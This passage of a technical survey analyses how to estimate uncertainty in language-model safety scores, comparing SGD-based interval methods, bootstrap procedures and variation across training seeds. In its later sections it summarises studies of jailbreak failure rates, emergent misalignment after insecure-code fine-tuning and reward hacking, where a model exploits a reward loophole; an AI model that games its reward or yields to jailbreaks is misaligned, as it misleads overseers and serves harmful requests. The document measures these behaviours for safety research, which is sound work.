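At the highest learning rate, one run does as well as 200 refits. At lower rates the intervals are too short, by about as much as the formula for short segments predicts. The curvature in this logistic regression is about 0.25, so at a learning rate of 0.004 the product εat is 0.5 and the interval should be 46% of its full length. The observed length is about 43% of the 0.26 that the Gaussian approximation gives. An analyst can check for this by doubling t, since the rescaled intervals will lengthen noticeably if the segments are too short.

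With segments of 500 steps, gaps of 100 steps and minibatches of 4, the 200 draws process 480,000 examples, or 480 passes through the logistic dataset. That is modest compared with 200 refits, but far more than the five passes in Fraser and colleagues' fine-tunes. The developer would also have to keep a running average of the weights during training, because one saved checkpoint per pass isn't enough to compute it.

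### What other procedures need

Lam and Wang's *Cheap Bootstrap for Fast Uncertainty Quantification of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) compares several ways to obtain the same kind of interval. The method of batch means, which Chen and colleagues adapted to SGD in 2020, is the closest to Li and colleagues' procedure. It divides one trajectory into consecutive batches of iterates and uses the variation among the batch averages. Lam and Wang note that the analyst has to choose the number of batches and that the method is sensitive to how well SGD has converged. Random scaling also uses a single trajectory and doesn't require choosing a number of batches, but it updates a matrix with one row and one column per weight.

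*Scalable Statistical Inference in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Singh and Shukla, 2026) shows that batch means can work with as few as two batches, however many parameters the model has. For a single parameter, the error of the overall average divided by its estimated standard error follows Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, where m is the number of batches. The 95% interval is therefore wide when there are few batches, extending 12.7 standard errors either way with two batches and 2.26 with ten.

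Singh and Shukla also correct the bias of short batches. They compute a second variance estimate with batches twice as long, double it and subtract the original estimate. In the one-parameter example, batches of 1,000 iterates recover 95% of the variance and batches of 2,000 recover 97.5%, so the corrected estimate recovers 2 × 97.5% − 95% = 100%. Their simulations used regressions with 20 to 50 parameters.

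In 2018, Fang and colleagues proposed the online multiplier bootstrap, which trains perturbed copies of the model alongside the original. Every copy receives the same data, but each of its updates multiplies the gradient by a fresh random number with mean 1 and variance 1. This imitates resampling with replacement, in which each example appears a random number of times, once on average. Fang and colleagues used 200 copies for regressions with 10 or 20 parameters, which took about 200 times as much computation as plain SGD.

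HiGrad, by Su and Zhu, starts with one run and splits it into branches that each receive different new data. The final interval combines all the branches, so no ordinary run is left at the end.

Lam and Wang's own method, the cheap bootstrap, needs only a few extra runs. Offline, it repeats SGD on B resampled datasets, and online, it trains B perturbed copies in parallel. For one parameter, let θ be the original estimate and θ₁ to θ_B the estimates from the extra runs. The 95% interval is

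θ ± t_B × √( Σ(θᵢ − θ)² / B )

where t_B is the 97.5% quantile of Student's t-distribution with B degrees of freedom. This works because, in large samples, the error of the original estimate and the deviation of each extra run from it are independent Gaussian variables with the same variance. The multiplier t_B is 12.7 for one extra run, 4.3 for two and 3.2 for three. Lam and Wang report that three extra runs gave better coverage than the older methods, though with wider intervals.

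Bootstrap intervals that use the quantiles of the draws need more draws. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) shows that a fixed number of draws is enough for valid coverage in large samples, but that number must be at least 39 for a two-sided 95% interval and at least 19 for a one-sided one. One of the paper's applications is the multiplier bootstrap for SGD.

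| Procedure | Training it requires | Uses only one ordinary run? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One run at a fixed learning rate | Yes |
| Batch means, random scaling | One run with a slowly falling learning rate | Yes |
| Online multiplier bootstrap | The original run and many perturbed copies | No |
| HiGrad | One run that splits into branches | No |
| Cheap bootstrap | The original run and a few extra ones | No |

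The batch-means method needs only one run, but its theory assumes that the learning rate falls as a power of the step number, with an exponent between ½ and 1, and it centres the interval on the average of the iterates. Language-model developers commonly lower the rate to nearly zero by the end of training and release the final weights. The cheap bootstrap depends less on the shape of the trajectory, but three extra runs take as much compute as training with three new seeds. Its online version also starts every copy from the same initial weights, so the results leave out the effect of initialisation.

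### Losses with several minima

*Online Bootstrap Inference with Nonconvex Stochastic Gradient Descent Estimator* (Zhong, Kuffner and Lahiri, 2023) extends the multiplier bootstrap to losses with several isolated minima, provided that each has positive curvature in every direction. In the limit, the interval has the correct coverage for whichever minimum the original run reaches. Some perturbed copies may end up at other minima, so the procedure drops any copy whose final weights are too far from those of the original. On a five-parameter mixture of two Gaussians, whose loss has two equally good minima, the nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 93% to 96% of the time.

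Dropping those copies is wrong for a comparison of seeds, because the interval then excludes, by design, minima with different harmfulness rates that another seed might have reached. Zhong and colleagues cite theoretical work in which every local minimum of a deep network is also a global one, but two models with the same training loss can still refuse different requests.

*An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime* (Yu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) instead keeps the learning rate constant and studies the stationary distribution across all basins of the loss. The loss may have any shape near the origin but must rise at least quadratically far from it. One example is x² + 10 sin x, which has two minima. Under further conditions, SGD has a unique stationary distribution, and the average of a function of the weights over the iterates obeys a central limit theorem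 around that function's mean under the stationary distribution.

The function must grow no faster than linearly with the size of the weights. A harmfulness rate meets this condition because it lies between 0 and 1, so this is the only one of these theorems that applies directly to a safety score. But the result is useful only if the run is long enough to move between basins many times. A run that stays in one basin will give too narrow an interval, centred on that basin's harmfulness rate rather than the overall mean. Yu and colleagues' experiments used robust regressions with ten parameters.

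These conditions are so far from deep learning that they fail even for a network with two weights. Consider a network that multiplies its input by u and then by v, with a loss of ½(uv − 1)². Every point where uv = 1 is a minimum, so the minima form a curve along which the loss has no curvature, which violates the conditions of Li and colleagues and of Zhong and colleagues. The loss also stays at zero as the curve extends to infinity, whereas Yu and colleagues' conditions require it to rise there.

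Weight decay, a small penalty on large weights, fixes part of this problem. Adding ½λ(u² + v²), with λ between 0 and 1, leaves two isolated minima and makes the loss rise quadratically. However, the gradient still grows with the cube of the weights, and Yu and colleagues allow only linear growth. The curvature along the old curve of minima is also only 2λ, so with λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.02, an average would need about 50,000 updates to recover 95% of the variance in that direction.

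Yu and colleagues also assume that part of the gradient noise has a continuous distribution. This assumption fails for language models trained with plain SGD, because text consists of discrete tokens and so only countably many minibatch gradients are possible at any given weights.

### Finite samples and heavy tails

Most of these guarantees hold only in the limit of infinitely many updates. Sheshukova, Samsonov and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Approximation and Multiplier Bootstrap for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, bound the error of the multiplier bootstrap after n updates. Depending on the learning-rate schedule, the gap between the bootstrap distribution and the true one can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n. For methods that plug an estimated covariance into the limiting Gaussian, they prove a rate of n^(−1/4) under one common schedule. Ignoring constants, these rates correspond to errors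 of 0.01 and 0.1 at n = 10,000. The bootstrap can be more accurate because its perturbed copies reproduce the covariance after n updates, which still differs from the limiting covariance.

Heavy-tailed gradient noise is a more basic problem. If a few minibatches produce enormous gradients, the variance of the noise can be infinite, in which case G doesn't exist. Blanchet, Glynn and Yang (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, cite evidence of heavy-tailed noise in deep learning and show why the standard intervals fail. If the probability of a gradient larger than r falls as r^(−1.5), the error of the averaged weights after n updates shrinks as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2). After a million updates, the error has fallen by a factor of about 100, compared with 1,000 under the standard theory.

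Blanchet and colleagues divide the error by a measure of noise from the same iterates, which cancels the unknown scale. They estimate this ratio's quantiles from short auxiliary runs, so the original run alone isn't enough. Clipping, which caps the size of each gradient, would prevent infinite variance, but Sheshukova and colleagues point out that it also changes the limiting covariance.

These two papers, like those of Lam and Wang and of Singh and Shukla, assume strong convexity, meaning that the loss has a single minimum and its curvature is above some positive level everywhere. Their theorems therefore don't cover the weights of a modern neural network. The delta method can extend an interval procedure from the weights to any smooth score, but only if the procedure is valid for the weights, which these theorems don't establish for such networks.

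In Li and colleagues' experiments, the closest thing to a score is the output of a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They altered an image of a zero so that the classifier labelled it a one, with a log-odds of 16.5. The 95% interval for the log-odds ran from −10.9 to 30.5, so it included both answers. However, the model has only one layer, and its log-odds is a linear function of the weights.

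### Three spreads in the one-parameter example

The one-parameter example, with 10,000 measurements and minibatches of 10, meets the conditions for inference from a single run, so it allows an exact comparison of iterates, new data and new seeds. The last column uses the earlier assumption that moving w by 0.01 changes the harmfulness rate by half a percentage point.

| Source of variation | Variance of w | Standard deviation of the harmfulness rate |
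|---|---|---|
| Late iterates of one run, learning rate 0.02 | 0.001 | 1.6 points |
| Rescaled one-pass averages from the same run | 0.000095 | 0.5 points |
| Fitted minimum over new datasets | 0.0001 | 0.5 points |
| Final weights over seeds, constant rate of 0.02 | 0.001 | 1.6 points |
| Final weights over seeds, rate decays fully | near 0 | near 0 |

A recipe includes its training data, so uncertainty about a recipe's score doesn't include the spread over new datasets. That spread matters to a developer who plans to collect a new set of refusal examples and train on it. The developer also needs to account for the seed, and the two variances add up to 0.0011 at the constant learning rate, or about 0.0001 if the rate decays fully.

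Unscaled iterates match the spread across seeds only when the learning rate stays constant and every seed leads to the same basin. Rescaled averages estimate the effect of new data rather than new seeds.

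## What repeating training over random seeds measures

In the one-parameter example, a short calculation gives the spread across seeds. For a language model, researchers have to train several times and compare the final scores. Any single-run method has to match the resulting seed spread. However, the size of that spread depends on which stage of training the researchers repeat, and part of it can come from the test rather than from the models.

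### What a new seed changes

| Stage repeated | What a new seed changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Initial weights, order of the text, dropout | Text corpus, architecture, hyperparameters |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | Order of the examples, dropout | Pretrained base, examples, hyperparameters |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Order of the examples, dropout, initial adapter weights | Pretrained base, examples, hyperparameters |
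| Reinforcement learning | Order of the prompts, the sampled answers that the model learns from | Starting model, prompts, reward rule |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each training step, and many recipes don't use it. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate. The adapter is the pair of small matrices that LoRA adds to each frozen weight matrix. Usually one matrix starts at random values and the other at zero, so runs with different seeds behave identically at first and diverge only during training.

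The last column of the table shows why repeating training over random seeds measures only part of the uncertainty. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier et al. (2021) found that data sampling, initial weights and hyperparameter choice all markedly affected results. New seeds vary only the initial weights.

Two training runs with the same seed can still differ, because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and training amplifies the differences. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this effect on language models with one billion weights. They gave every pretrained model the same safety training and recorded how often it failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to prevent a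 refusal.

Chang and colleagues measured how strongly failure rates correlated across prompts between pairs of models, after correcting for decoding noise. The correlation was 0.985 for two safety-trained copies of a single pretraining run and 0.814 for models from pretraining runs with different seeds. When they repeated the pretraining with the original seed, the correlation was still only 0.844. Sharing just the initial weights or just the data order made no detectable difference.

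Rounding differences therefore change a long pretraining run almost as much as a new seed does. This weakens the case for using matched seeds as a control when comparing long training runs.

### Repeating only the last stage

Most studies of seeds repeat only fine-tuning and keep the same pretrained base, because pretraining is expensive. Chang and colleagues show how much variation this can miss. They did three pretraining runs on each of 25 corpora, then safety-trained the model from each run with two seeds, which produced 150 final models. The safety-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

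Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in the models' average failure rates to the corpus, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the safety-training seed. If a developer has settled on one corpus, only the last two sources remain. Repeating only the safety training would capture 19/51, or 37%, of the remaining variance, so the estimated standard deviation would be about 61% of the standard deviation from both sources. These shares are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 16% to 59% for the pretraining run and 11% to 37% for the safety-training seed.

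Estimating a corpus's average from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. The corpus averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the noise was about as large as the differences between corpora. Choosing one model per corpus put a pair of corpora in the wrong order 23.4% of the time.

The pretraining run matters even more for red teaming. Part of the prompt set combined harmful requests with 91 attack templates. The most successful template stayed the same in 67% of model pairs when the safety-training seed changed, but in only 27% when the pretraining run changed. A team that repeated only the safety training would conclude that its ranking of attacks was fairly stable.

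Whether to vary the base model depends on the claim. If the developer will always start from the same base model, that model is part of the training procedure and should stay fixed. Showing that one safety training method works better than another in general requires testing both on several base models.

### Seed spread in refusal rates

Fraser and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on versions of two general-purpose instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, without safety-related questions. Each of the four model-dataset pairs has 25 checkpoints, one for each epoch (pass through the data) of each seed's run. They tested each checkpoint on SORRY-Bench at temperature 0 and with random decoding at temperature 0.7.

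Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in all four combinations, with every seed. With further epochs, the harmfulness rate either kept rising or stayed at the higher level. A rising rate is a problem for methods based on checkpoints, because the differences between checkpoints then include a trend as well as random variation.

The seed mattered most for Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs and tested at temperature 0.7, where five seeds gave harmfulness rates from 73% to 82%. The expected range of five draws from a Gaussian is 2.33 standard deviations, so this 9-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points.

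That figure includes decoding noise, which could contribute at most 2.0 points with 440 prompts and one answer to each. Removing that much noise would leave 3.3 points. The larger problem is that the figure comes from the most extreme of 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch at this temperature. If all 20 had the same true spread and were independent, the widest of their ranges would typically be about four standard deviations, which implies a spread of 2.2 points. Checkpoints from the same run are related, so the effective number of combinations is smaller and the implied spread somewhat larger. A typical spread in this experiment is therefore probably between 2 and 3 points, including decoding noise.

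Even a spread of this size can change a conclusion. The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at temperature 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped, so a researcher with a single run might have found the opposite. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini five times on Alpaca through OpenAI's interface. These models were safer on average than the original, apparently because OpenAI applies its own safeguards, but their safety also varied widely between seeds.

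Fraser and colleagues also made new versions of both datasets by replacing the human-written answers with Llama's own, and fine-tuned Llama on each with five seeds. Harmfulness was much lower than after training on the human-written answers. The difference was much larger than the spread across seeds, so a single run on each version would probably have been enough to detect it.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for three recipes based on Qwen3-8B. Across up to twelve epochs, the largest difference between the seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe answers to harmful requests and 8.0 points for over-refusal on XSTest, a test that includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These maximums come from many comparisons, so they overstate the typical difference.

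Some papers on refusal use "seed" for the number that controls decoding. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that repeated sampling from fixed models flipped the decision between refusing and complying at an average rate of 19.4% at temperature 1.0 and 7.8% at temperature 0. These rates measure decoding noise rather than variation across training seeds.

### Occasional failures

A standard deviation describes seed variation well if the scores are spread fairly evenly around their mean. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found scores that were not spread this way. They used LoRA to teach Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason in Greek and trained the same configuration three times. The seed set the initial adapter weights and the order of the data. Decoding was deterministic, so all the variation came from training.

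| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The average score has a standard deviation of 4.4 points across the three runs. With so few runs, the 95% interval for that standard deviation is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two of the runs have almost identical scores and the third is nearly 8 points lower. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest this looks more like an occasional failure than symmetric variation.

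If they are right, the standard deviation is misleading. The mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations runs from about 65 to 82. No run scored close to the centre of that range, 73.8, and the best run scored well below its upper end. A more useful summary would give the normal score, the score after a failure and the probability of failure. Three runs can't establish that probability. If one run in ten fails, three runs will include no failure 73% of the time.

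Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the variation from training as roughly twice the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points. That figure is presumably the half-width of a 95% interval, which would make the item-sampling standard error 3.4/1.96, or 1.7 points. The standard deviation across seeds is 4.4 points, 2.5 times as large. Dividing the full range of 7.7 points by 3.4 would give a similar ratio, but only by coincidence, because the range tends to grow with the number of runs.

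The seed affected some measures much more than others. In all three runs the model reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of its reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words. A developer therefore can't measure the spread across seeds on one benchmark and apply it to another.

Occasional failures also happen in pretraining. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Changing the seed changed the initial weights and which examples were in each minibatch. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but two of the ten runs at the largest size finished with much lower accuracy than the others after sudden spikes in their loss. Those two runs counted as outliers, and none of the 40 smaller models did by the same criterion.

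The weights of the two failing runs began to look unusual long before accuracy fell. However, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, so their method would save little computation. They also found that models with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. Models with similar average scores can therefore give quite different answers. These models had no safety training, so the results don't show how often refusal training fails.

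### Misalignment, reward hacking and cognitive biases

A moderate spread across seeds can reverse a study's yes-or-no result. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code and on secure code, using two seeds. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse on a ten-point alignment scale. Two models met this criterion with both seeds and three with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 0.99 points with the first seed (not significant) and 2.06 points with the second (significant).

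A significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other, so these three models may have effects close to the significance threshold. The second seed produced the larger effect in all five models that showed misalignment. If the two seeds were interchangeable, the same seed would produce the larger effect in all five models one time in sixteen. This pattern could be chance, or the second seed may have put the training examples in an order that causes more misalignment.

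In reinforcement learning, the seed can also affect when a behaviour appears. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in the reward instead of doing the task. They defined its onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's sampled answers exploited the loophole. They trained Qwen3-4B ten times with each of eight recipes, then repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five. The median onset in one group differed from the median in the other by 23.5% on average, and the correlation between the two groups' rankings of the recipes was only 0.67.

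The seed spread therefore depends on when in training the score is measured. It is small well before the onset of hacking, when nearly every run has a low rate of hacking, and well after, when nearly every run has a high rate. In between, the spread is large because some runs have switched and others haven't. A spread measured at one step may be wrong a few hundred steps later.

The same experiment shows that five repeated runs can be an imprecise standard. Deng and colleagues built a simulator of the training process, fitted it to ten runs of a smaller model and used it to predict the onset in the larger one. The simulator's median error was 11.3%, about half that of the five real runs.

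Some behavioural scores vary less. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three seeds each and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as a tendency to be influenced by an irrelevant number in the question. On average, the bias scores varied slightly more across seeds than accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The two aren't quite comparable, since bias scores range from −1 to 1 and accuracy from 0 to 1.

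The average also hides large differences between biases. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Models with the same pretrained base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. This supports Chang and colleagues' finding that fixing the base removes much of the variation.

### Noise from a finite test

The results so far treat a difference in scores between seeds as a difference between models. Jordan (2024) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* that most of this difference in ordinary image classification is noise from the test set.

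Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs, accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. When Jordan split the test set in half, the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their higher scores on the first half were mostly due to luck with particular images.

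The explanation is that the networks make nearly independent errors. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get test example i wrong. If an error on one example doesn't make errors on others more likely, the number of errors in a run is like the number of heads from n biased coins, and the variance of the error rate across seeds is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. The small excess provides an estimate of the true variance between runs, meaning the variance of the error rate over the whole population of similar examples:

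σ² = n/(n − 1) × [ observed variance − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) ]

For the 64-epoch networks, σ is only 0.033 points. After four epochs, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points and the estimate of σ was 0.52, so the differences between runs were real at that stage.

For tasks with two classes, Jordan derives a formula that needs only one run:

variance across seeds ≈ (error rate) / 2n

The formula relies on the trained networks being calibrated as a group, meaning that if a share q of the runs puts certain examples in class A, then a share q of those examples belongs to class A. A random run is wrong about such an example with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). The prediction for that example has variance q(1 − q) across runs, which is half the probability of an error. Averaging over n independent examples gives the formula. On 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, the formula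 explained 99.6% of the variation in the observed spreads.

This formula predicts seed spread from one run without using any iterates, but it doesn't apply to a refusal benchmark because its calibration condition fails. The condition requires that if 30% of runs fulfil a certain group of requests, 30% of those requests ought to be fulfilled, but every SORRY-Bench prompt calls for a refusal. For a harmfulness rate of 78% on 440 prompts, the formula would give a standard deviation of 3.0 points, but independent errors can produce at most 2.0.

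If errors are independent, the seed spread can't exceed √(e(1 − e)/n), where e is the average error rate, because the average of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) can't exceed e(1 − e). This limit is the item-sampling standard error, which testers can calculate from one run. A seed spread well above it is evidence of real differences between runs.

A spread below the limit may be nothing but test noise. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts. At an over-refusal rate of 20%, independent errors could make the difference between two runs vary with a standard deviation of up to 3.6 points. The largest of 36 such differences could easily reach the 8.0 points reported in *Safety for Whom?*

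Jordan's account also means that adding seed variance to item-sampling variance can count the same noise twice, because the luck of a particular run on particular prompts contributes to both. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) resamples five training seeds with replacement and then resamples prompts within each selected seed, which can double-count this noise. If it draws prompts separately for each seed, it also underestimates the uncertainty from prompt choice, because it treats the five sets of prompts as independent when they are the same prompts.

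### When the training data leave behaviour open

Jordan found two exceptions to the rule that runs hardly differ. The first was unstable fine-tuning. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-large 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, the test scores had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, and the real differences between runs had an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points. For the smaller BERT-base, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21.

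The second exception was distribution shift, where test examples differ systematically from the training data. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the true standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, had already proposed a reason for larger variation under shift. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on data like the training data. The seed then determines which of these models the developer gets. The models can behave very differently on other inputs because training did not favour one behaviour over another.

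Across 50 networks trained on ImageNet with different seeds, accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs was only weakly related to accuracy on the altered ones, so choosing the run that scored best on the ordinary photographs would not have helped to find one that did well on the altered ones.

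D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect when they measured gender bias. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between a model's treatment of gendered pronouns and the actual share of women in different occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

The two accounts are compatible. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether accuracy varied more than it would if errors were randomly distributed. They found no excess variation on the standard ImageNet test, and Jordan later found the same, but they did find it on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

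The limit for independent errors makes it possible to compare these results with the studies of language models:

| Test | Standard deviation across seeds, in points | Most that independent errors allow |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs (Jordan) | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet, ordinary photographs (D'Amour and colleagues) | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet, pixelated photographs (D'Amour and colleagues) | 2.4 | 0.18 |
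| Jailbreak prompts (Chang and colleagues) | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| Greek reasoning (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| SORRY-Bench, most extreme case (Fraser and colleagues) | 3.9 | 2.0 |

The jailbreak result belongs with the shifted tests because its spread is nearly four times the limit, even though the safety training included jailbreak examples. However, many of the prompts share an attack template, so a run that is weak against one template fails on many prompts together. If the templates are a sample of possible attacks, a larger set of templates would remove some of this excess spread.

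The SORRY-Bench result is less certain. The extreme case exceeds the limit, but a typical spread of 2 to 3 points would be close to it. There is still good reason to expect real differences, because the instruction datasets contained no safety-related questions, so the training loss did not directly constrain how the models responded to harmful requests. The same applies to emergent misalignment, where the training data are code and the test covers unrelated subjects. Ordinary refusals should be more stable when the model has had safety training on similar requests, since the loss then directly penalises the wrong behaviour.

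Developers with several runs can check this for their own test by repeating Jordan's split. They would rank the runs on half the prompts and see whether the ranking holds on the other half, keeping prompts that share a template or category in the same half. If it doesn't hold, releasing the run with the lowest harmfulness rate gains almost nothing, because its advantage is specific to the prompts in the test.

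## Why one training run misses part of the variation in deep networks

A developer with only one run can't compare seeds, but can compare the run's late checkpoints. Using the spread of their scores in place of the seed spread relies on four premises:

1. The run has reached a stationary distribution by the time the developer starts saving checkpoints.
2. Runs with other seeds end in the same distribution.
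3. The saved checkpoints are numerous and independent enough to show how wide that distribution is.
4. The learning rate gives the distribution the same width as the seed spread.

All four conditions hold in the one-parameter example with a constant learning rate. They are weaker than the four assumptions of Mandt and colleagues because they don't require Gaussian noise or a quadratic loss, but deep networks can still violate each of them.

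### Training that has not settled

A language model's loss usually keeps falling until the developer stops training. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that loss fell throughout pretraining for models with 14 million to 410 million weights. A run that is still improving has not reached a stationary distribution, so the differences between its checkpoints reflect progress as well as noise.

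Suppose a model's harmfulness rate falls steadily by 6 points over 20 checkpoints. The standard deviation of those 20 scores is about 1.9 points, even if none of the change was random. An error bar based on it would resemble the spread across seeds only by coincidence. Subtracting a fitted line would remove a steady trend, but it would also remove some of the slow random movement that the developer wants to measure.

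Lowering the learning rate creates another trend. Under Mandt and colleagues' assumptions, the fluctuation of the weights keeps the average loss above its minimum by

(ε/4S) × Tr(BBᵀ)

where ε is the learning rate, S the minibatch size and Tr(BBᵀ) the gradient variance summed over all the weights. In the one-parameter example this excess is 0.0005 at a learning rate of 0.02, and it vanishes as the rate falls to zero, although the centre of the distribution stays where it was. A score that curves with the weights shifts in the same way. Checkpoints from before the decay therefore come from a noisier model than the one the developer releases.

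Along some directions, the weights have no stationary distribution at any learning rate. Where the loss is flat, nothing pulls the weights back, so gradient noise makes them follow a random walk whose variance grows by ε²b²/S at each update, where b² is the per-example gradient variance in that direction. If the gradient noise is also zero, the weights stay where early training left them.

Suppose the earlier network with two weights, u and v, has the loss ½(uv − 1)² on every training example, which is zero wherever uv = 1. Small gradient steps leave u² − v² almost unchanged, so the starting point determines where on that curve training ends. With one seed, training starts at u = 2 and v = 0.2 and ends near u = 2.05 and v = 0.49. With another, it starts at u = 0.5 and v = 1 and ends near u = 0.83 and v = 1.20. Both networks fit the data perfectly, so every minibatch gradient is zero and the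 late checkpoints within each run are identical. A test score that depends only on u would therefore have zero spread across those checkpoints and a large spread across seeds.

### Different seeds and different basins

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested whether image classifiers with the same initial weights end in the same basin when their training images are randomly ordered and altered in different ways. They trained two copies of a network, then measured the error of 30 networks spaced evenly along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. They counted the copies as linearly connected if the error rose by no more than 2 percentage points along the line, which allowed for noise. A larger rise meant that a barrier separated them. They averaged the results over three initialisations, with three pairs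 of runs for each.

Only the smallest network, LeNet, gave linearly connected copies from the start. For all the others, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. Frankle and colleagues then trained a single network part of the way, copied it, and finished training the copies with different data orders. Judged by test error, the copies ended up linearly connected if the split came late enough:

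| Network | Images | Earliest split that gives linearly connected copies |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Start of training |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% of training |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% of training |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% of training |

The copies that split later also had less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues ruled this out for the two CIFAR-10 networks by showing that the results did not change when every copy got a full-length run after the split.

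Late checkpoints all come after this early phase, so they share the basin it led to. Restarting from a late checkpoint with a new data order would not help, because the new run would normally end in the same basin.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of ResNet-20 with the same initial weights and data order, and removed every other source of randomness. Slightly changing one weight at the start was enough to leave a barrier between the final networks. Equally small changes made 0.5% of the way through training left much lower barriers. This sensitivity may explain why Chang and colleagues found that repeating a pretraining run with its original seed changed the model almost as much as using a new seed did.

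A barrier between two networks might only reflect the order of their neurons, since reordering a network's neurons changes its weights but not its behaviour. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as they could. The barriers did not shrink, although a better matching method might still reduce them.

A barrier on the straight line between two basins also doesn't mean that they are isolated, because curved paths of low loss often connect them. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) followed such a path between two trained networks and found that accuracy stayed about the same while the predictions changed. We should therefore judge an error bar from one run by whether its networks behave as differently as networks from separate runs.

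Fort and colleagues found that checkpoints from one CIFAR-10 training run made similar predictions, while runs from different initial weights disagreed much more. They also tested the classifiers on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the training classes. For each of several methods, they calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence among five networks, which is zero when all five give the same probabilities. It was 0.384 for independent runs and 0.153 for networks from a single trajectory. Gaussian distributions fitted to the recent iterates gave even lower divergences, 0.087 when the fit included five directions of joint variation and 0.034 when it treated every weight separately. The last method is similar to SWAG without its low-rank part.

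These figures aren't ratios of seed spread to checkpoint spread, because two networks can disagree on many images and still have the same accuracy, as Jordan's work on test-set noise showed. But checkpoints that make the same mistakes miss the part of the seed spread that comes from different runs failing on different test items.

Some samplers raise and lower the learning rate in cycles so that one run can visit several basins. Fort and colleagues trained ResNet-18 this way for three cycles of 50 epochs. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks from different cycles of one run were still significantly less diverse than networks from independent runs.

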